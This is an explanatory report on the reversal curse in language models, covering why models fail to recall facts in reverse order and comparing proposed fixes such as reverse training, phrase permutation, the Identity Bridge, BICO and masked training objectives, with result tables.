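# Proposed fixes for the reversal curse in language models

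## What is the reversal curse, and why do more examples in the same order not cure it?

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in which it learned it. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can usually say who Tereshkova was. But if every such sentence in its training put the name first, the model may do no better than a random name when asked "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and summarized it as models trained on "A is B" failing to learn "B is A". Within days, Allen-Zhu and Li reported the same failure in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), under the name "inverse search".

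A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In next-token prediction, the standard training objective, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller set. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, in this report always from left to right. A fact's "entities" are the name and the description in it. "Forward" means the order in which the fact appeared in training, and "reverse" means the opposite order.

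The slogan is slightly imprecise, since most facts are not identities. The reverse of "Tom is the parent of John" is "John is the child of Tom". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore writes a fact as A R B and its reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R. Swapping A and B without inverting the relation can produce nonsense. For example, a model that has read "John is tall" should not complete "tall is" with "John".

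The reversal curse concerns recall from the weights. All but very weak models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put the forward statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse, GPT-3 models of every size scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. By contrast, *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an in-prompt version of the curse in a weaker GPT-2 model, on sentences such as "The son of Michael is John".

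### Where the asymmetry comes from

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions. For the sentence "A is B" the chain is

P(A) × P(is | A) × P(B | A is)

and training raises each factor. The last one holds the fact. No factor anywhere in the chain is the probability of A given B, so nothing in the objective rewards the model for getting from B to A.

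In principle, Bayes' rule gives the reverse probability from the forward ones: P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B). But a network has no built-in step that applies Bayes' rule to its own weights. It answers a question about B starting from its internal representation of B, and no training step has made that representation lead to A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

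Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), turned this into a theorem for a one-layer transformer, the smallest version of the network design behind most language models. Their sentences have three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. After a change of variables, the prediction depends on a single table of weights Y, with a row for the entity in the prompt and a column for each possible answer:

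P(answer x | entity e) = exp(Y[e, x]) / Σ exp(Y[e, x′]), summed over every token x′

Training on "A → B" increases the entry Y[A, B], roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The reverse question uses Y[B, A], which is in a different row. If B has only ever appeared as an answer, training never changes row B, and all its entries stay at their initial value of zero. The forward probability approaches 1, while the reverse probability stays at or below 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. This holds even though the training set shows other pairs in both orders.

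The proof relies on some strong simplifications, including a single layer and a separate token for each entity. So Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 missing reversals. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It shows that, among all the solutions that fit forward-only data, training favours one in which the block of weights needed for the reverse direction is exactly zero.

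Wang and Sun, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026), attribute the curse to how transformers represent concepts, particularly their difficulty with binding, which roughly means tying an entity's different appearances to one stored concept. This explanation may well be compatible with the one based on the training objective. If A as an answer and A as a question shared one representation, an update to one could carry over to the other, but Zhu and colleagues' table has no such sharing.

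### Three tests and their scores

Most later work on the curse reuses one of three set-ups. In the first, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model's training data would already include them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, with each fact worded 30 ways per order. Then they tested the one-order facts in both directions, using prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

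The second test uses real people and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, then asked for the child of each parent it had named. This is weaker evidence because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap between the two directions.

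Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The models also trained on questions and answers about half the people and were tested on the other half. The easiest reverse question listed all six attributes, and the model had to give only the person's first name.

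| Test | Model | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, name first in training (Berglund and colleagues) | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented celebrities, description first in training | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Real celebrities and their parents | GPT-4 | 79% | 33% |
| Synthetic biographies, five shuffled rewordings each (Allen-Zhu and Li) | GPT-2 design, trained from scratch | 96.6% | near 0% |

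The 50.0% in the first row is partly due to the scoring, because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name, but the scoring does not explain the zeros. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no detectable difference across 12 fine-tuning runs on four model sizes, so there was no sign of the reversed fact that a better prompt could bring out.

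Newer models do much better than GPT-4. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Questions counted as forward if they followed the order of the entities in the article. The paper compared the two directions only on facts that a model could reproduce in something close to the original passage. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

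A gap of 9 points is far from the total failure in the controlled tests, probably because the web states most well-known facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues use Zipf's law to explain why the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. A few things get most of the mentions, so many facts appear rarely, and perhaps in only one order.

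Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only at recall. That seems too generous, because a multiple-choice question puts the candidate answers in the prompt. A model with no link from B to A can still recall the forward fact about each candidate and see which one leads to B.

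Reasoning before answering may work in a similar way. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to reason at length about what it had learned. On pure reversals, the model scored well above chance by proposing answers and checking them, but it never inverted a fact directly. It still scored well below the same model with the facts in its prompt.

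### Why paraphrases help forward questions only

More data works very well for forward questions. With a single biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's model answered 9.7% of forward questions correctly after fine-tuning. With five rewordings of each biography and the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6%. A single fixed text lets the model tie an attribute to whatever words come before it. When the wording and sentence order vary, the name is the only reliable cue, so the model attaches the attribute to the name.

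Every paraphrase that keeps the order trains the model to predict the attribute from the name, so adding more of them strengthens the association only in that direction. In Zhu and colleagues' table, Y[A, B] keeps growing while Y[B, A] does not change. Berglund and colleagues tried adding paraphrases on a small GPT-3 model, expanding the invented-celebrity set to 100 facts per group, with 100 wordings each and 40,000 documents in all. Reverse accuracy was 0.0% in both groups.

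In one variant of the biographies, every sentence starts with the person's full name, so the name also appears after some of the attributes. Reverse accuracy still stayed near zero, presumably because the model can copy the name from the opening sentence instead of recalling it. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li placed attributes before the first mention of the name, but they point out that the question then no longer reverses the training order.

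In three experiments, training a model on other facts in both orders did not teach it to reverse a fact it had seen in only one. Berglund and colleagues included 30 celebrities in both orders in their training set so that the model might learn that the relation can be reversed, but these examples had no effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed reverse questions and answers for 50,000 people into training, and accuracy on the other 50,000 remained near zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) withheld only 200 of the 40,000 possible sequences in one dataset, the reversals of 200 test facts. Models trained with next-token prediction still scored near 0% on those.

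This is surprising because models can apply some ways of retrieving facts to new facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee trained one model on a set of facts in five forms and another on the same facts as plain statements only. Both then learned new facts as plain statements. The first model was far better at retrieving the new facts through the other forms, which it had never seen used for those facts. But the paper's two example forms, "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", both go from country to capital. A new way of asking can use a forward link the model has already learned, but a reverse question needs a link that training never built.

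### What a fair test of a fix needs

The tested facts must appear in only one order in the training data, which is easy to get wrong. Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with a fix that has a model rewrite the training facts, and found that the rewriting helped on pure reversals. They attribute the gain to the rewritten text, which probably reproduced the test questions. The gain disappeared on a second dataset that nobody had rewritten. They also separate strict reversals from those that a model could answer by chaining other facts, which is sensible because chaining is a different skill.

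It matters just as much whether *other* facts appear in both orders in the training data, and papers differ on this. If they do, a model that reverses the tested fact has applied a pattern from that data to a new case. If they do not, the model has no examples of reversal to learn from, so the task is much harder and failure counts less against the model. A fix that adds the reversed form of the tested fact to the training data may still be useful, but it shows neither ability, because the model no longer has to infer the reversed fact.

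Every reverse score needs the forward accuracy beside it, because a method could otherwise improve one direction while worsening the other, or seem balanced because it is poor at both. Scores also depend on the form of the question. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reuses the invented celebrities but scores the correct name against three wrong ones, so random guessing earns 25%, whereas it earns close to zero when the model must write out the name. A model fine-tuned on name-first facts never has to produce those names as answers, so it might fail reverse questions only because the names are improbable outputs. Chaudhry and colleagues ruled this out by adding training examples in which the model simply outputs a random name from the set.

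Evaluations of a fix must also account for the computing it uses. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training uses every word twice, once in each direction, which doubles the number of tokens the model processes. They therefore compare it with a data-matched baseline, which has seen the same texts, and a compute-matched baseline, which has processed the same number of tokens. A method that beats only the data-matched baseline may do so because of the extra training.

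## Can reversing or rewriting the training text cure it?

If a model cannot get from B to A because its training text never put B first, the obvious fix is to change the text. This works very well for the facts in the changed text, but it mostly fails to teach the model to reverse other facts.

### How reverse training works

Golovneva and colleagues make a reversed copy of every training text and train on both versions. They shuffle originals and copies together, so the model need not meet a text and its copy side by side, and the objective is still next-token prediction. The main choice is what to reverse. Their example is a sentence about Tom Cruise, which reads as follows without his birth date:

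| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Word reversal (every word changes place) | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Entity-preserving reversal (names stay whole) | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Random-segment reversal (random pieces stay whole) | York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse, New / born / Cruise was |

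Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate model, called an entity detector, to find the names, then reverses the text but keeps the words within each name in their normal order. Random-segment reversal needs no detector. It cuts the text into pieces of random length, up to some maximum, and puts them in reverse order with a special marker between them (the slashes in the table). A cut may split a name, as it does with New York, but the cuts fall in different places each time the text is used in training, so most names stay whole some of the time.

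Token reversal is the crudest version, because it can also scramble the pieces of a word. If the tokens of "Pfeiffer" were "Pf", "eif" and "fer", the model would read "fer", "eif", "Pf". Word reversal avoids this by reversing the order of the words before dividing them into tokens.

The model reads all these copies from left to right. In the entity-preserving copy, Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name comes before Cruise's, so the model now learns to predict the son from the mother. Golovneva and colleagues compare the copies to a second language. The backward syntax distinguishes them from normal text, so learning to write backwards does little harm to the model's normal writing. They hope that a fact learned in the reversed language will carry over to the normal one, much as training on code can help with mathematics. The method depends on this transfer because people ask their questions in normal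 language.

The model needs a way to tell forward text from reversed text. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on bare chains of the form A → B → C, which have no grammar to indicate the direction. When they added reversed copies without marking them, the model confused the entity before B with the one after it in 44% of its answers. Putting simple markers around the reversed copies reduced this to zero.

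### Why the unit of reversal matters

Golovneva and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 pairs of made-up entities, in sentences such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". The training set had every pair in the forward order and half of them in reverse as well. The test covered the missing reversals. A model trained the standard way scored zero, even though it had seen thousands of examples of the rule.

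| Training | Two-word entities | Three-word entities | Five-word entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal trains the model to produce "a64 a12" after "b42 b54". But the question contains "b54 b42", and the right answer is "a12 a64". The model has to reverse both names as well as recall the link between them, and this probably gets harder as the names get longer. Entity-preserving reversal keeps the names as they appear in the question. In the terms of Kitouni and colleagues, the model needs training text with the entities in reverse order, but token reversal also reverses the tokens within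 each entity.

The results on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies are similar. When the question listed all six attributes, models with standard training, token reversal or word reversal never recalled the person's full name. Entity-preserving reversal raised this to 99.0%, and reversing random segments of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.8%. But when the question asked for only the last name, word reversal scored 99.3% and entity-preserving reversal 0.3%. In a word-reversed biography, the last name comes before the rest of the name, so the model learns to produce it directly from the attributes. In an entity-preserving copy, the last name comes after the first name, and the model cannot produce it without writing the first name first. The model seems to have learned to make predictions in a particular order, which is narrower than being able to identify the person from the attributes.

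The 99.0% also depended on mixing questions and answers about other people into the training from the start. When Golovneva and colleagues trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, entity-preserving reversal scored 83.9%. When the question gave only three of the six attributes, the score fell to 23.9%, compared with 87.8% under mixed training.

When the question gave only the birth date, every method scored near zero. Each biography opens with the person's name, so the reversed version ends with it, and the model reads all six attributes before it has to predict the name. It can use them in combination, so nothing in training forces it to connect the name with the birth date alone. Shuffling the sentences does not solve this, because the name still comes after all of them. This is a serious limitation, since a real question is much more likely to contain one clue than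 six.

### Large gains on invented facts, small ones on real facts

Reverse training comes close to curing the reversal curse on the invented celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, using random segments of up to 25 tokens. Reverse recall rose from 0% to 99.0% for names and from 4.0% to 70.0% for descriptions, while forward accuracy hardly changed. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in its first 64 tokens, but the same rule applied to the baseline.

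Entity-preserving reversal scored 89.7% on names but only 6.0% on descriptions. A description is usually not a named entity, so the method reverses it word by word. Segment length matters because short segments also break up descriptions. In a smaller model with 1.4 billion weights, recall of descriptions was 10.7% with segments of up to 5 tokens, 33.7% with up to 10 and 70.7% with up to 25. It dropped slightly to 67.3% with segments of up to 50.

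The more realistic test is pre-training, where a model picks up most of its facts from ordinary text. Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained several models with 1.4 billion weights. The reverse-trained models processed 1 trillion tokens forward and the same trillion reversed. The data-matched baseline processed that trillion forward only, and the compute-matched baseline processed 2 trillion tokens of normal text. Without any fine-tuning, the models had to name the parents of real celebrities and the celebrity children of those parents. The table gives each model's accuracy with one attempt per question and its average score on nine standard benchmarks.

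| Pre-training | Celebrity to parent | Parent to celebrity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, compute-matched | 1.6% | 0.9% | 49.4 |
| Standard, data-matched | 0.4% | 0.8% | 47.5 |
| Token reversal | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1 |
| Word reversal, with 5% entity-preserving | 0.8% | 3.6% | 47.6 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 1.2% | 1.6% | 48.8 |

The best accuracy in the harder direction was only 3.6%, though that is four times the compute-matched score. With ten attempts per question, the model reached 10.4%, against 3.9% for the baseline. Small models are bad at this task in both directions, and accuracy was still rising when training ended, so a bigger run might do better. Still, the gain is far smaller than on the invented celebrities, where the training set repeated each fact many times in short, single-fact sentences.

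Pre-training on a trillion tokens of reversed text also did not enable a model to reverse new facts. Golovneva and colleagues took the model that had scored 3.6% and fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities without adding reversed copies of the new facts. Its reverse recall was 0.0% for names and 0.3% for descriptions.

The main drawback is that every text uses twice as many tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train on only half as much text. Entity detection takes further compute, so Golovneva and colleagues used it for only 5% of the pre-training data and reversed the rest word by word. Reversing random segments avoids this extra step and does better on the benchmarks, but it loses most of the gain in naming a celebrity when given the parent.

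Whether the method improves general performance depends on how much training text is available. With random segments, the benchmark average is 1.3 points higher than for the data-matched baseline and 0.6 points lower than for the compute-matched one. A developer who is running out of text therefore gets a small general improvement along with better reverse recall, but one with plenty of text would do slightly better on the benchmarks by training on more of it.

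Coda-Forno and colleagues raise another concern, that changing the data may distort the statistics of language. The benchmarks show little sign of serious damage, at least at this scale. The 0.6-point deficit might be entirely because the compute-matched model saw twice as much distinct text.

### Shuffling phrases, and whether this leaks the answers

*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to cut each sentence into meaningful chunks, such as a name or a phrase. During fine-tuning, the chunks of each sentence appear in original, reverse or random order, with equal probability. Tags mark the reversed and random versions. Because these versions replace the original sentence, the number of training tokens stays about the same, and cutting the sentences is the only step that adds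 much computation.

On the invented celebrities, this raised reverse recall of names from 0 to 100% in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The same model also learned roughly 1,500 facts about real people, in the form "A's father is B". Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 6.2% to 94.9%, while accuracy on the forward question fell by about two percentage points. In a third dataset, the training text gave each answer before its question, and the reverse test was to answer the question. Reverse accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, but forward accuracy dropped from 100% to 90%.

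Cutting the text into meaningful chunks rather than fixed chunks of five words makes little difference for names (95.3% against 96.7%). It matters more for descriptions, where meaningful chunks scored 72 and fixed chunks 44 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the output matches the correct wording. On the third dataset, fixed chunks reached only 52% in the reverse direction.

Wang and Sun write that reversing and permuting the training text "circumvent the problem" and leave the model with less generalizing to do. They are right. One of the training sentences describes Dominic Mullins as a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. Reversing its chunks puts the free-diver before the name, which is the link the model is tested on. Reverse training does the same. One could object that this leaks the answers, but "leak" is too harsh if it suggests cheating, because both methods use only the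 training text and could be applied to any new document without knowing what people will ask about it. They are legitimate ways to store a fact in both directions, even if the model infers nothing.

### Having a model write out the reversals

Reversed text is ungrammatical, and reversing it doesn't replace the relation with its inverse. A capable model can do better, because it can easily reverse a fact in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* uses this ability to prepare the training data. A model reads each sentence and writes down what follows from it. The instructions give the example of turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second prompt, the model is given the whole training set and asked to list everything that follows from one document. Fine-tuning then uses both the original text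 and the inferences.

With this extra text, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the invented celebrities rose from near zero to close to perfect, about the same as when it had all the facts in its prompt. On this multiple-choice test, the normally fine-tuned model scored below chance because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new text using the other names as answers too.

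The added inferences also helped with rephrased questions and simple chains of logic, which reversed text is not designed to help with. But a model has to generate all this text, and with the second prompt it has to process the entire dataset again for each document. That is feasible for a few thousand documents but hardly for a pre-training corpus.

### The Identity Bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* adds statements to the training text that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, yet adding them is enough for a one-layer transformer to produce the reverse fact.

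The reason lies in which solution training prefers. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Four weights matter for this couple: f links Alice to Alice, l links Alice to Bob, g links Bob to Alice, and m links Bob to Bob. The reverse question depends on g, which no training example directly constrains. Among all the weights that fit the data, training tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple, repetitive patterns. For one couple, the main part of it is

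√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

With forward facts only, l must be at least 1, while f and m can stay at 0. At l = 1 the expression equals 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0, the reversal curse. The identity statements force f and m up to 1 as well. For g between 0 and 1, the expression then equals √(4 + (1 − g)²), which is smallest at g = 1. Four equal weights make a simpler pattern than three equal weights and a zero, so training raises g even though the reverse fact is missing from the text. The full proof covers many couples and shows that g ends up above zero.

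The proof also assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". In effect, the model is given the fact that the two relations are inverses and has to learn only who is married to whom. This may be a reasonable idealization of a pre-trained model.

The simple version failed in a real model, a Llama with 1 billion weights fine-tuned on 100 randomly matched couples. Trained with statements like "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reversals and often copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. A successful training text combined a longer statement, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of each forward fact. It raised reverse accuracy to about 50%, compared with almost zero for the forward facts alone.

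The longer statement seems to help because it gives "Alice's husband" and "Bob" a shared property, the name Bob. The model learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice and extends this to Bob. Similarly, a model that has learned that one resident of Japan speaks Japanese may infer that another does too.

No training sentence goes from Bob to Alice, so this is much closer to inferring the reverse fact than training on reversed text is. However, the statements supply the inverse relation, and somebody has to write them with that relation in mind. The result is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only about 10% for names of three tokens. It also varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Many real names are at least three tokens long, so for now the Identity Bridge is more a proof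 of principle than a practical fix.

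## Can a training objective that predicts in every direction cure it?

A developer can change what the model has to predict instead of adding reversed text. If training sometimes hides A and has the model predict it from B, the objective includes the probability of A given B, which next-token prediction leaves out. This works well on short facts, including some on which reversed text fails. However, the model still seems to need training on each fact in the reverse direction.

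### BICO: letting a left-to-right model look both ways

Some of the clearest evidence that the objective matters comes from GLM, a language model that can be trained either to fill in blanks or to predict the next token. It was pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text using the words on both sides. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on the invented celebrities, with names before descriptions. With the blank-filling objective, the models recalled 88% and 74% of the names from the descriptions. With next-token prediction, both scored 0%. Pre-training in both directions therefore doesn't prevent the reversal curse for facts that the model later learns in one direction, which matches what Golovneva and colleagues found after pre-training on reversed text.

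Llama, like most language models, lets each position draw only on earlier tokens. Lv and colleagues devised a fine-tuning method called BICO that lets each position also draw on later tokens (bidirectional attention). Removing the restriction alone causes problems because Llama's attention depends on the distance between tokens, and it was trained only on distances to earlier ones. BICO therefore treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind.

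BICO then hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest of the text. Half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction instead. Without any of these steps, the model tended to keep writing after it should have stopped. After fine-tuning, the model goes back to reading and writing from left to right.

Reverse recall of names rose from 0 to 68.3% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and to 71.7% in a 13-billion-parameter one. Forward accuracy also rose slightly. But when the training text put descriptions first and the test asked for the description of a named person, the two models scored 1.0% and 1.3%. The right description became more probable, but usually not enough for the models to write it.

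Lv and colleagues suggest that the model learned in pre-training that any one person can be described in many ways, so a name doesn't determine which description to give. The length of the descriptions may be a simpler explanation, for reasons given below. Length may not explain everything, though, since GLM is trained with whole stretches of text hidden and still scored below 2% on this test.

BICO did little for reversed maths problems, which replace a number in the question with x, state the answer and ask for x. Accuracy rose from 5.33% to 6.53%, a statistically significant gain, and stayed at 38% on the normal problems. The small gain is perhaps unsurprising, because solving for x means working backwards through a calculation rather than recalling a fact. In a small translation test, a model fine-tuned with BICO on 100 Chinese-to-English phrases translated 69% of them back into Chinese,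 compared with 63% after next-token training and 51% before any fine-tuning.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem. Take a text of only two tokens, x₁ and x₂. There are two ways to split its probability into predictions:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

Each side is a factorization of the same joint probability. The two sides are equal for the true probabilities, but next-token prediction trains only the left side, so a model can estimate that side very well and still do very badly on the right.

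Kitouni and colleagues say a model has the factorization curse if the probability it assigns to a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens. Left to right is one of D! possible orders for a text of D tokens, or about 3.6 million for ten tokens.

The obvious remedy is to train on all the orders. For two tokens, the average over both is

½ [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [log P(x₂) + log P(x₁ | x₂)]

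Masked training involves the same four terms. The model learns P(x₁) and P(x₂) when both tokens are hidden, and P(x₂ | x₁) and P(x₁ | x₂) when only one is. For longer texts, instead of going through the orders one by one, training can draw a new masking rate for each example, uniformly between 0 and 1, hide that share of the tokens and have the model restore them. The objective is still the same if the different rates are suitably weighted.

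Earlier bidirectional models, such as BERT, used a fixed masking rate, typically 15%, which works poorly for long entities. To learn to produce a name from a description, the model must sometimes be trained on the description with the whole name hidden, because any visible part of the name makes the rest easier to predict. If each token is hidden independently at a rate of 15%, all five tokens of a name are hidden together about once in 13,000 examples. If the rate is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each example, the chance of hiding all k tokens of an entity is 1/(k + 1), or one in six for the same name. At 15%, a 20-token description would almost never be fully hidden, which may be why BICO could not recall descriptions.

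A second problem is that a model trained with 15% of the text masked always has most of the text as context, so training doesn't prepare it to write a long answer from a short question.

Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on made-up pairs of entities, invented biographies and Wikipedia passages. They used a different network design for each objective, but got consistent results when they repeated the experiments with a single design. The table gives forward accuracy, then reverse accuracy.

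| Test | Next-token prediction | Fixed masking rate | Uniform masking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up pairs | 100% / 0% | 21% / 22% | 100% / 100% |
| Biographies: birth date from name / name from birth date | 100% / 0% | 8% / 8% | 100% / 68% |
| WikiReversal | 14% / 4.3% | 3.4% / 2.7% | 11% / 7.9% |

The 68% is impressive because reverse training scored near zero on the same task, recalling a name from a birth date alone. Unlike reversal, random masking sometimes hides the other attributes and leaves the birth date, so the model has to connect the name with just that date.

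Such examples are rare, which probably explains why learning was slow. Forward accuracy on the biographies soon reached 100%, while reverse accuracy was still climbing after 20,000 training steps. Kitouni and colleagues regard this slow learning as the approach's main limitation. Predicting a word from a few scattered words is much harder than predicting the next word, so they suggest starting with easy predictions and gradually making them harder.

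WikiReversal is the most realistic of the three tests and has the weakest results. Its passages mention two related entities in a known order, such as "Agostino Magliani [...] was a native of Laurino". The forward question asks where Magliani was born, and the reverse question asks who was born in Laurino. The uniform rate nearly doubled reverse accuracy, but only to 7.9%, and lowered forward accuracy by three points. These models were small, with about 100 million weights, and had no pre-training, so low scores are expected. A pre-trained Mistral model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned by next-token prediction, reached 21% forward but only 5.2% in reverse, about the same as before fine-tuning.

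The scores were much higher when a fact's forward question could appear in training and its reverse question in the test, or vice versa. The uniform-rate model then scored 66% forward and 46% in reverse, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token prediction. The objective can evidently reverse real facts when each is stated in a few words, as a question with its answer, but it has much more difficulty with facts within a passage.

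### Does it reverse relations that run only one way?

A model trained to predict in every direction might learn only that A and B are associated. That would be a bad fix, since the model could then wrongly infer "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob".

The chains A → B → C are a good test of this because a model trained on unmarked reversed copies of them mixed up B's two neighbours. With a uniform masking rate, Kitouni and colleagues' model answered every question correctly in both directions without markers. Masking keeps every word in its place, so the model can always tell which entity came first.

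Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a similar check with nonsense words. After training their models on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they asked them to complete "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had only linked the two words would answer "femp". The models trained with masking never gave that answer, although they could often answer questions that were properly reversed.

### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

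BICO changes how the model attends to text, and uniform-rate training is mostly for models built for it. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect from an ordinary chat model without changing its design. In their training examples, the user's message contains a masked copy of the text and a request to restore it, and the model's reply contains the full text. The masked copy might read "[MASK] Barrington, known [MASK] and [MASK] for being [MASK] acclaimed director". The masking rate varies at random between 5% and 95%.

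The model still learns the reply by next-token prediction. But when it predicts "Daphne" at the start of the reply, the description is already in its context, in the masked copy above. Training therefore raises the probability of the name given the description, even though the model attends only to earlier tokens. As in reverse training, B comes before A in the training text, but here the model always generates normal sentences, and nobody has to find the entities first.

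Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and compared it with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of the same size that writes by filling in masked positions over several steps. The test sets were the invented celebrities, 100 invented biographies and 92 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. All the paraphrases keep the original order of the facts. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that the model produced, with the forward score given first and the reverse score second.

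| Fine-tuning | Paraphrases | Celebrities, name first | Celebrities, description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, next-token prediction | No | 37.4 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 12.1 / 0.2 | 37.7 / 28.2 |
| Llama, next-token prediction | Yes | 91.0 / 0.4 | 92.5 / 7.1 | 96.2 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 39.6 |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning | No | 65.8 / 94.9 | 99.2 / 92.3 | 97.1 / 59.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 |
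| Llama, masked fine-tuning | Yes | 96.9 / 99.6 | 92.8 / 83.2 | 96.5 / 81.6 | 90.5 / 79.4 |
| LLaDA | No | 87.3 / 91.3 | 86.4 / 79.0 | 89.2 / 69.6 | 90.8 / 77.8 |
| LLaDA | Yes | 96.7 / 99.4 | 99.4 / 97.3 | 99.1 / 85.7 | 90.0 / 78.5 |

With only one version of each text in the training data, masked fine-tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning on every test in both directions and roughly matches LLaDA. It also scores 92.3% on recalling descriptions from names, where BICO scored 1%. The scoring is more lenient than the exact match used for BICO, but that hardly explains such a large gap. A likely reason for the improvement is that high masking rates often hide a whole description.

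With masked fine-tuning, paraphrases are no longer essential, though they still help with names in the biographies. They lower the score on the Wikipedia articles, perhaps because they replace words with synonyms and answers are scored on the original words. With ordinary fine-tuning, paraphrases that also rearranged the facts raised the reverse score on Wikipedia to 62.8%, well below the 93.0% for masked fine-tuning.

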